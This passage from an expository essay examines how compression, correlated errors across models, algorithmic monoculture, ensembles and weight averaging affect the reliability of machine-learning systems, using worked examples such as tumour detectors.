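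The researchers conclude that compression largely preserves factual knowledge and damages reasoning. They report that the model pruned with Wanda retained 84% of its performance on knowledge tests, but that figure includes correct guesses. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and the pruned model kept 43% of the original's lead over guessing. Even after accounting for guessing, it did worse on GSM8K, where guessing hardly helps and it kept 25% of the original score.

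Von Rad and colleagues also measured robustness, using noisy inputs and shifted data. GPTQ kept 97% of the original's robustness score, Wanda 84% and Minitron-Width 79%. A developer choosing between the last two by MMLU score would have picked Minitron-Width, the less robust one. This reversal fits the argument against benchmark scores, but across 17 combinations of model and method, robustness generally rose with retained performance. Another distilled model, made from Qwen-2.5-7B, lost no robustness overall.

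The choice of test also influences what compression preserves. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that knowledge survives best because developers have long judged compression methods on exams like MMLU, and they call this a case of Goodhart's law. As evidence, they changed the calibration text, which a pruning method runs through a model to decide which weights matter. Replacing ordinary web text with mathematics and science problems raised a pruned Llama model's GSM8K score from 36.9% to 55%. Some of the new text came from GSM8K, so the gain may not extend fully to other kinds of reasoning.

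Long inputs can expose damage that short tests miss. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five quantisation methods on five models, mostly with texts of more than 64,000 tokens. The two 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than 1 point on average, while the 4-bit methods lowered them by between 1.8 and 6.9. When the task was to find a fact hidden in a long text, in any of 26 languages, the worst 4-bit method, which is the default in some popular software, lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score by 59 points but slightly raised that of the similarly large Qwen-2.5-72B. A buyer therefore can't infer from one model how another will respond to the same method.

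### Which languages lose most

One way to check for losses on rare cases is to test a pruned model in languages that make up only a small part of its training text. *M-Wanda* (2025) found that the damage from pruning Llama models rose sharply as the share of weights removed increased from 45% to 50%, especially in underrepresented languages. In *Towards Inclusive NLP* (2025), removing 40% of a multilingual model's weights reduced accuracy by 7.9% in Kannada, 4.8% in Arabic and 3.1% in English.

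However, a language's rarity alone doesn't predict the loss. With the worst 4-bit method, Mekala and colleagues measured an average loss of 14 points in widely used languages other than English and 8.4 points in less common ones. Von Rad and colleagues found no consistent extra loss in less common languages, and *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports no disproportionate multilingual loss with another common family of methods. Adding more languages to the calibration text doesn't reliably help. In *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a balanced mixture of languages helped a pruned Llama model in Hindi and Marathi but made it much worse in Tamil.

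Some of the answers that a pruned model can no longer write are still in the model. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, pruned half the weights of Qwen3-8B and asked it the same questions before and after. When the model had to write the answer itself, accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Of the Swahili questions that the original model had answered correctly both in writing and by multiple choice, the pruned model got 39% right only by multiple choice. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote "the 15th century" but still chose the right date from a list.

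Across all the languages, the share of questions for which the model's most likely answer was correct fell from 46.9% to 37.8% after pruning. The share with at least one correct answer in ten random attempts hardly changed, going from 57.0% to 56.3%. Yue and colleagues found the reverse pattern in reinforcement learning, which improved first attempts but reduced what a model could solve in many attempts. In Swahili, showing the pruned model one worked example before the question narrowed its gap to the original from 23.5 points to 5.5. A multiple-choice test would miss most of this damage, and users can avoid some of it by writing better prompts.

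### Comparing a model before and after compression

Two models can have the same accuracy and still answer many questions differently. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) uses the term "flip" for an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It found that quantisation usually changed accuracy by 2% or less but could flip up to 13.6% of answers. If 13.6% of answers flip and accuracy falls by 2 points, 7.8% have gone from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. The 2-point fall therefore understates the loss to anyone who relied on the answers that used to be right.

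The first step in checking a compressed model is therefore to run it and the original on the same inputs and list every answer that changed. Some of these changes have other causes. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland in which restarting the software, or changing how many inputs it processed together, flipped some answers. A tester can measure how often this happens by running the original model twice and varying these conditions between runs, and should attribute only the changes beyond that rate to compression.

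Next, the tester compares the models on groups named in advance, such as rare types of tumour or less common languages. Testing both models on the same inputs makes it easier to detect a loss in a small group. Suppose a hospital has 200 slides of a rare tumour. On 14 of them only the original detector is right, and on 4 only the compressed one is right, so accuracy has fallen by 5 points. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 only about 3% of the time. If each detector had been tested on a different set of 200 slides, with accuracy near 80%, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 8 points, too wide to distinguish a 5-point loss from chance. The hospital should also test the detector in the way staff will use it, since a loss can appear in one format and not in another.

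If a rare group does worse after compression, a small model trained from scratch can help show why. If that model does equally badly on the group, the likely cause is size, meaning that the model needed the capacity the developer removed. If it does better, the compression method is probably at fault, and another method may avoid the loss. M-Wanda reports an example of the second case, in which Llama models with half their weights pruned did no better than smaller intact models, even though the pruned models had more weights left.

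The comparison also has to account for how much training each model received. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained a model with the Llama-3.1-8B design on 200 billion tokens, pruned half of it and trained it on another 50 billion. They compared it with models of the same size as the pruned one, trained from scratch on either the last 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

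| What they removed | Pruned, then retrained | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Part of each layer's width (Minitron) | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

Pruning is the better choice for a developer who already has the large model and has enough compute for only the last 50 billion tokens. With the full training budget, the small model trained from scratch beat the ones made by removing layers or width. It did not beat the one with individual weights removed, but that model runs no faster on most hardware. All eight tests are ordinary benchmarks, so a developer would still have to compare the models on rare groups and shifted data. A buyer who can't train a model from scratch can use a published smaller model from the same family as a rough substitute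 for one, though its training may have differed in other ways.

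## Measuring whether different models fail together

A hospital that buys a second tumour detector gains protection only on the slides that the first detector gets wrong and the second gets right. If each detector errs on a share p of slides, and r is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both err on the same slide is

$$p^2+r\,p(1-p)$$

If the detectors were independent, both would be wrong on a share p² of slides. The other term is the covariance of their errors, with an error recorded as 1 and a correct answer as 0. Each detector's errors then have a variance of p(1 − p), and r is the covariance divided by that variance. The table applies the formula to two detectors that are each wrong 5% of the time.

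| Correlation r | Both wrong | Chance that one is wrong when the other is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

Correlation between failures matters more for reliable systems. Two independent systems that each fail once in 1,000 tries fail together once in a million. If their failures have a correlation of 0.1, they fail together about 100 times in a million.

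### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate programmers write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) was the first large test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor, and each had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

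Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed.

A program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from California failed on all of them. As a backup, the Californian program would have caught none of the Virginian program's failures. It failed on 936 tests in all, so if the two programs failed independently, we would expect less than one joint failure. The correlation between their failures is only about 0.59, because the Californian program also failed on 613 other tests. When two systems have different error rates, counting how many of one system's failures the other would have caught is more informative than the correlation.

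About half the faults involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. More than one programmer tested for an angle of zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 occurred when the first program also failed. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Another possibility is that compilers and tests catch one-off slips but miss common misconceptions. In that case, testing would improve each program but make the remaining errors more alike.

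The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers were students with little work experience. It found that N-version systems may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, but it didn't show that they don't work. Some proponents of the method attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

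Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. To show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs, a tester would need about three billion runs without a joint failure.

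Cost used to be the other obstacle to writing many versions of a program. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people have begun experimenting with the approach again. The versions can still share mistakes, and this problem could be worse if one model writes them all.

### Shared mistakes in language models

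Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in the published answers of hundreds of models. They counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
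| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, by 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 on HELM. A shared base architecture added 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often. On HELM, two models from different companies would be expected to agree on 60% of their joint errors if both had average accuracy, and on 74% if both were one standard deviation above average. The corresponding figures on Hugging Face are 40% and 45%.

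Buying models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how often two models fail together. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions, and comparing their answers fails to detect the error on 2.4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 12%, and the comparison fails to detect the error on 7.2%.

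The random baseline is also too low if one wrong option is more plausible than the others. If three quarters of all wrong answers go to one option and the rest divide evenly between the other two, two models that err independently will agree 59% of the time when both are wrong, which is nearly as high as the HELM figure.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy. It builds on an earlier one called error consistency:

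$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. Two models that are each 80% accurate would match on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions if they were independent. If they match on 84%, k is 0.5. When two models are equally accurate, k equals r in the formula for joint failure. The new measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives each option.

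Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands were more similar to each other. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

Shared mistakes also affect models that grade other models. Without an answer key, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, scored against an answer key, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A company that uses one model to check another may therefore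 miss mistakes that both models make.

### Whether higher scores erode diversity

If more accurate models make more similar mistakes, pursuing higher scores could reduce diversity across the field, even if each model becomes more robust. But models' mistakes can become more similar without the models failing together more often. The table compares two invented pairs of models.

| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
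|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 40% | 10% |
| Correlation of errors | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Both wrong | 20.8% | 6.4% |
| One is right when the other is wrong | 48% | 36% |

The stronger pair fails together much less often, and a user would be better off with it, but its second model is less valuable as a backup. A company that assumed the stronger models fail independently would expect them to fail together on 1% of questions, when the true rate is more than six times as high.

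The evidence for the trend comes from comparing models with different scores, so it doesn't show that raising a particular model's score makes its errors less distinctive. Wrong answer keys could also contribute to the trend. If 3% of a test's keys are wrong, two models that answer those questions correctly will both be marked wrong on them. If each model is marked wrong on 5% of the test overall, at least three fifths of their apparent errors will be shared.

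Question difficulty may explain much more. Suppose two models take a test that is half easy questions and half hard ones. Each model gets 98% of the easy questions and 62% of the hard ones right, and their errors are independent within each half. Each model is then 80% accurate overall. If their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. Instead, both are wrong on 7.2%, a correlation of 0.2, only because they find the same questions hard.

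Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the kind of leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies). They estimated each model's ability and the difficulty of each answer option, then looked for agreement beyond what these estimates predict. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than predicted. Goel and colleagues had considered difficulty a minor factor because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. The later study's option-level estimates adjust for difficulty much more finely.

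That adjustment can also remove too much, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models. If every model chooses the same wrong option, the method treats that option as difficult and no longer counts the shared mistake as excess agreement. Jo and colleagues demonstrate this with 40 random forests, which are closely related classifiers built from decision trees, trained to predict people's incomes. The forests did not appear correlated when analysed alone. Their similarity became visible after the researchers added other kinds of classifier and some artificial models that succeeded independently at random. Similarly, OpenAI's models did not appear correlated when analysed alone, but did when analysed with other companies' models.

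They also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain any pattern of shared errors. In the extreme case, each question has its own hidden factor that determines which models get it right, so the baseline explains all the agreement between models.

The right baseline depends on the decision. An estimate of how often a system and its backup will both fail shouldn't adjust for the difficulty of the cases, because a missed tumour harms the patient however hard it was to see. Knight and Leveson took the same view of their programs, holding that the cause of a joint failure doesn't matter in operation. The cause does matter when deciding whether to replace the backup. If two models fail together because they come from the same company, another company's model may help, but if every available model tends to misread the same slides, the hospital probably needs a pathologist or a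 different kind of test.

A hospital can estimate the joint failure rate directly by running both detectors on the same labelled slides. If each detector is wrong on 5% of 1,000 slides, the hospital should expect two or three joint errors when r is 0 and about 26 when r is 0.5, a difference that is easy to detect. It should repeat the count on slides from changed conditions, such as a new stain, because detectors whose errors are usually unrelated could fail together there.

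### Forecasting errors

Multiple-choice tests are artificial, so Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about real events whose outcomes were already known. A model's error on a question was its predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

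The figure exaggerates how much the models have in common, because the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts to calculate their errors. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question and one who always answers 60% have perfectly correlated errors, though they share no information. Kim and colleagues' analysis of their third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted jobs, has a similar weakness, because they subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings.

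A more useful check is whether combining the forecasts improves accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better. The three models scored 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182. These scores, together with the models' average errors and the correlations between them, imply that the mean of the three forecasts would score about 0.150. That is modestly better than the best single model but far worse than the 0.084 scored by the site's human forecasters.

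Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had begun to copy the models' mistakes. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, human forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict. After he allowed for movement towards the true outcome, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, so the result is only weak evidence that no copying occurred.

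### Predicting joint failure from how models write

A buyer would like to know which models fail together without testing every pair on every task. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Their measure uses file compression, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. If C(x) is the compressed size of one answer, C(y) that of another, and C(xy) that of the two joined together, the distance between them is

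$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes and the joined text compresses to 800, the distance is 0.8. If the answers share many patterns and the joined text compresses to only 600 bytes, the distance is 0.4. Tieman and Markou then scrambled each answer and removed the part of the distance that the scrambled versions predicted. The remainder reflected the order of the text, not just which characters it contained.

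The researchers compared these distances with shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. Their baseline for each pair accounted for how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answers, which partly corrects for wrong options that many models choose. Pairs whose writing differed more tended to fail together less. The correlation was −0.216 after they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among those with the least similar.

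This is a weak guide to any particular pair, since a correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variation in the rankings. The measure is also only indirect evidence of how developers trained the models, because it is based on the models' output, which instructions or sampling settings may also affect. A buyer could use the measure to choose which pairs to test first.

Similar wording does not necessarily mean a similar method. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs that people submitted to competitions on Kaggle, a machine learning site, between 2019 and mid-2026. Programmers usually pick a random seed arbitrarily, and 42 is a popular choice because of a Douglas Adams novel. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a seed used 42. That share grew roughly three times as fast after ChatGPT's release as before it.

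Burtch measured similarity in wording by comparing short sequences of code, and similarity in approach with a neural network designed for searching code. After ChatGPT's release, programs within a competition became more alike in wording but not detectably in approach. Variable names and routine data handling converged, while calls to machine learning algorithms did not. He suggests that people leave routine choices to the assistant and make the main ones themselves.

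The result does not rule out some convergence in approach. In a separate comparison, competitions with more AI-written comments also had somewhat more similar approaches, though this effect was about half as large as the one on wording. Kaggle rewards contestants for beating each other, which gives them a reason to differ that people in an ordinary office may not have. Different code can also share a fault, as Knight and Leveson's programs did when they failed on the same tests despite ranging from 327 to 1,004 lines.

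### When everyone uses the better algorithm

Monoculture is the use of one model, or of closely similar models, by many decision makers. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) proves that it can do harm even when conditions stay the same, whereas the usual worry is that the decision makers will all fail at once when conditions change. In the paper's model, two firms hire one candidate each, one after the other in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under certain conditions, each firm does best by choosing the algorithm whatever the other does, yet together they hire worse candidates than if both had used human evaluators.

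An example with invented numbers shows how. Two candidates are equally strong and a third is weak. A human evaluator ranks the weak candidate first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. The algorithm ranks the weak candidate second 55% of the time and last 45%, but never first. Different evaluators err independently, and the two strong candidates are equally likely to come in either order.

| Your firm uses | The other firm uses | Your firm hires the weak candidate | One of the firms does |
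|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 26% | 52% |
| Algorithm | Human | 11% | 41% |
| Human | Algorithm | 30% | 41% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 27.5% | 55% |

Switching from a human evaluator to the algorithm lowers a firm's risk of hiring the weak candidate, whichever the other firm uses. The risk falls from 26% to 11% if the other firm uses a human, and from 30% to 27.5% if it uses the algorithm. So both firms switch, and the chance that one of them hires the weak candidate rises from 52% to 55%. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires last has to take the second name on the same list, which is the weak candidate 55% of the time. An independent evaluator would have assessed the remaining candidates afresh.

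The loss here is small, and two firms using the algorithm would do better than two firms using humans if it ranked the weak candidate last more than 48% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk in that market. It leaves other models of monoculture to future work.

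Kim and colleagues tested the theory by simulating job markets with real résumés and language models. Among the markets where firms used language models, the one where every firm used the same model was the worst at matching the best applicants to jobs. The best was one where each firm used a recent model from one of several companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but the models' higher accuracy more than made up for it.

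Another common objection is that a shared algorithm can shut the same person out everywhere. In a separate simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When the firms used various language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently at random. Some of that 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that getting a job matters more than getting an interview, and that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without whether firms share an algorithm or use different ones. Raghavan also co-authored the original theorem. Using different algorithms doesn't always protect a good all-round candidate. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C, leaving out B, who came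 second on both lists. If both firms used the first ranking, they would hire A and B.

They also reject the complaint that monoculture takes away people's power to improve their prospects, because using different algorithms can favour applicants with the time and money to apply in many places. They give more weight to the objection that independent algorithms bring more information to a decision. They respond that several algorithms could be combined into one that everybody uses, but they doubt that competing firms could do this in practice.

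The argument about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to tasks where one person's success takes nothing from another, such as detecting tumours. If every hospital uses the same detector, a patient whose tumour it misses may get the same wrong answer from a second opinion. A detector with different errors could find the tumour without harming anyone else.

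## Building redundancy into a system and counting its cost

A developer who wants a system to survive the failure of one part can run several models and let them vote. Suppose three tumour detectors are each wrong on 10% of slides, and a hospital accepts whichever answer at least two of them give. If their errors are independent, the share of slides on which the vote is wrong is

$$3\times 0.1^2\times 0.9+0.1^3=2.8\%$$

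If all three detectors are right or wrong together on half of the slides, voting does nothing for those slides, and the error rate becomes 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 6.4%. The hospital pays three times as much to run the detectors but removes about a third of the errors instead of nearly three quarters.

| Detectors voting | Error if independent | Error if they share one fate on half of slides |
|---|---|---|
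| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Very many | 0% | 5% |

The hospital could spend the same money on one detector that costs three times as much to run. That detector is the better choice if it errs on fewer than 6.4% of slides. A hospital that assumed the voting detectors' errors were independent would require an error rate below 2.8%, and might reject a single detector with a 5% error rate even though it would make fewer errors than the vote.

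### Ensembles and larger single models

Developers usually combine neural networks in a deep ensemble: they train the same network several times, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and average the predicted probabilities. Suppose a slide contains a tumour and two networks give it probabilities of 90% and 50%. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while their mean forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is exactly the variance of the two forecasts, so an ensemble's squared error is never higher than the average of its members' errors, though it can be higher than the best member's.

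An ensemble's running time and storage grow in proportion to the number of networks in it. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) cites experiments by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues in which five networks did much better than one, but using more than ten brought little further improvement.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members improves accuracy under distribution shift beyond what higher in-distribution accuracy would bring anyway. They plotted shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy for 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, then added ensembles of four networks. The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks. They were more accurate under shift than their members, but only by as much as their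 higher in-distribution accuracy predicted, so their effective robustness was about zero. Ensembles that mixed architectures did no better.

A single larger network can replace an ensemble. In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18s and a single wider network had nearly the same squared error on CIFAR-10 (0.084) and on a rebuilt version of it (0.210). Compared with one ResNet-18, they also improved on mostly the same images. The correlation between their image-by-image gains was 0.81 on the original test and 0.76 on the rebuilt one.

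Developers have also hoped to detect unfamiliar inputs by measuring how much an ensemble's members disagree. Members do disagree more on shifted images, but Abe and colleagues found that single networks are also less confident on those images. Among images on which single networks were equally confident, members disagreed about as much on familiar data as on shifted data. Measuring disagreement therefore mostly duplicates the information in a single network's confidence.

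Ensembles still have practical advantages, because they raise accuracy under distribution shift without any new design, and training a single network to match them isn't always easy. But all the networks in these experiments learned from the same images, so the result doesn't show how an ensemble would do if its members had learned from different hospitals' slides. An ensemble isn't worth its compute if a single network that takes the same compute to run does as well on slides from the new conditions.

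### Averaging weights

Averaging the weights of several networks into one network avoids the extra compute needed to run an ensemble, but it usually fails. If a developer trains two networks from different random starts and averages their weights, the result is no better than guessing. Averaging can work when both networks were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and their weights have not moved too far apart.

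Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, averaged CLIP with a version of itself that they had fine-tuned on ImageNet. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, their method, WiSE-FT, uses

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

with α set to one half unless the developer has a reason to choose otherwise. The shifted figures below are averages over five tests, which include the rebuilt ImageNet, sketches and ObjectNet.

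| Model | ImageNet | Shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| After full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beats both of the models it combines on both measures and takes no more compute to run than either. Fine-tuning distorted some of CLIP's features, and averaging recovers part of what was lost. The gain is easiest to follow when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, because averaging the weights then gives the same result as averaging the outputs. If the original model scores the right label for a sketch 4 points above a wrong one, and the fine-tuned model scores it 1 point below, the averaged model scores it 1.5 points above. On ordinary photographs, the fine-tuned model tends to be more confident, so the average tends to follow it when the two disagree.

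These experiments also bear on premise 3, the claim that benchmark-specific gains use up something that would have helped elsewhere. When Wortsman and colleagues raised the learning rate of fine-tuning from a very low to a moderate value, ImageNet accuracy rose by 5 points and shifted accuracy fell by 8. A developer who could only adjust the learning rate would face a trade-off. Averaging removed it, so the fine-tuned models had not reached the best achievable combination of the two accuracies. On six further shifts, averaging raised shifted accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over fine-tuning alone and lowered accuracy on the familiar data by at most 0.3 points.

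Averaging several fine-tuned models also works. Developers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the version with the best score. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged such versions instead. A "uniform soup" is the average of all of them. A "greedy soup" starts with the best version and adds each of the others only if accuracy on held-out data doesn't fall. The table shows the results for 72 fine-tuned versions of a smaller CLIP model.

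| Choice | ImageNet | Shifted tests | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single version | 80.4% | 47.8% | One model |
| Second-best version | 79.9% | 43.9% | One model |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% | One model |
| Greedy soup (5 versions) | 81.0% | 50.8% | One model |
| Ensemble | 81.2% | 50.8% | One model for each member |

The two best versions differ by half a point on ImageNet and by 4 points on the shifted tests, so picking the top ImageNet score leaves performance under shift partly to chance. The greedy soup matches the ensemble under shift and nearly matches it on ImageNet. It needs many fine-tuning runs, but a developer who searches over settings has already done them. Unlike ensembles, soups did not make the model's confidence more reliable.

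Most of this evidence concerns image classifiers. Soups of two older language models gained between 0 and 1.4 points on four text-classification tasks, but that experiment did not test them under distribution shift. Developers have since applied the method to large language models, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) averages language models of different sizes and finds that the result depends heavily on the mixing ratio and that a gain on one task can come with a loss on another. It leaves robustness for future work.

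In any kind of weight averaging, the warning sign is an averaged model that scores below the models that went into it. This happens mainly after fine-tuning with a high learning rate, and a test on held-out data reveals it immediately.

### What more models can't fix

Weight averaging produces a single model, so there is no second answer to compare with the first. A hospital that wants a backup needs several detectors that rarely all fail on the same patient. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how far a developer with one dataset can guarantee this.

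If a detector trained on a random set of slides has a probability q of misjudging a given patient, then k detectors trained on k separate sets all misjudge that patient with probability $q^k$. With q at 10% and three detectors, that is 0.1%. The developer needs three times the data to do this, or can split the existing data and get three less accurate detectors. For data split in half, Cohen and colleagues derive from earlier work that the worst-case bound on both models failing on the same patient is lower than the bound on failure for one model trained on all the data. That comparison assumes that the labels have no errors and that the model can represent a correct rule, and real slides may not meet either condition.

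Training several detectors on the same slides gives no such guarantee, because the slides may lack examples that every detector needs. Suppose one slide in 1,000 shows a rare type of tumour. A random set of 1,000 slides contains none of that type 37% of the time, and every detector trained on such a set may miss it. With 3,000 slides the probability is 5%, and every additional 2,300 slides or so reduces it tenfold. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, lowering the probability of joint failure to γ requires a dataset larger by a factor that grows with log(1/γ). The proof covers fewer than 1/(2ε) models, where ε is the error rate allowed to each model, so with an allowed error of 1% it covers up to 49 models.

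Other errors come from random choices during training, and for these, retraining on the same slides does help. Cohen and colleagues prove a bound for learners that are nearly replicable, meaning that with the same random seed they give the same answer for a patient after training on a different sample, except with probability ρ. For any patient with q below one half, and for at least a share 1 − √ρ of training sets, k runs with fresh seeds all fail with probability at most

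$$\left(2q+\sqrt{\rho}\right)^k$$

If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, the bound for three runs is 0.8%, which holds for at least 90% of training sets. Three independent detectors that each fail 5% of the time would all fail together only 0.0125% of the time. Replicable learners also need so much data that splitting the data usually requires less.

A shared pretrained model makes weight averaging possible, but it also adds another common cause of failure, which makes the detectors built on it poor backups for one another. Suppose one pretrained model in ten has a blind spot that makes every detector built on it wrong half the time for a particular patient, and the other nine cause no errors. Each detector's average error rate for that patient is then 5%. Three detectors with separate pretrained models all fail 0.0125% of the time, but three that share one all fail 10% × 0.5³ = 1.25% of the time, a hundred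 times as often.

A developer can find out which kind of error a model has by retraining it on the same slides with several seeds. New seeds won't help with the slides that nearly every run gets wrong.

### Training models to rely on different features

If unlabelled slides from the new conditions are available, a developer can use DivDis or D-BAT to train several models that fit the labelled data but differ in their predictions on the unlabelled slides. D-BAT rewards contradictory predictions on those slides, and DivDis rewards statistically independent ones. In the earlier example, where all the tumours have both an unusual shape and an unusual colour, one model may learn colour, and the reward for differing should then lead the next model to learn shape.

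Whether it does depends on the unlabelled slides. If colour and shape always point to opposite answers there, a shape model gives the opposite answer to a colour model on every slide, which suits D-BAT. If the two cues are unrelated, the two models' answers are independent, which suits DivDis. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports that neither method is best in all cases and that both depend heavily on how the misleading cue relates to the answer in the unlabelled data. A developer without labels can't know that relation in advance.

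This redundancy requires a training run for each model, and labelled slides to decide which model to trust. Such studies often report the accuracy of the best model in the set, which a developer gets only by picking that model.

Rewarding disagreement on every input can also backfire, as it did with some methods for preserving variety in reinforcement learning. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) finds that rewarding disagreement harms ensembles of large networks because most of their predictions are already confident and correct. If a network is right on 95% of images, changing its answer can help on only the other 5%. A developer should suspect this problem if ensemble members become less accurate on familiar data while their joint errors on shifted data stay the same.

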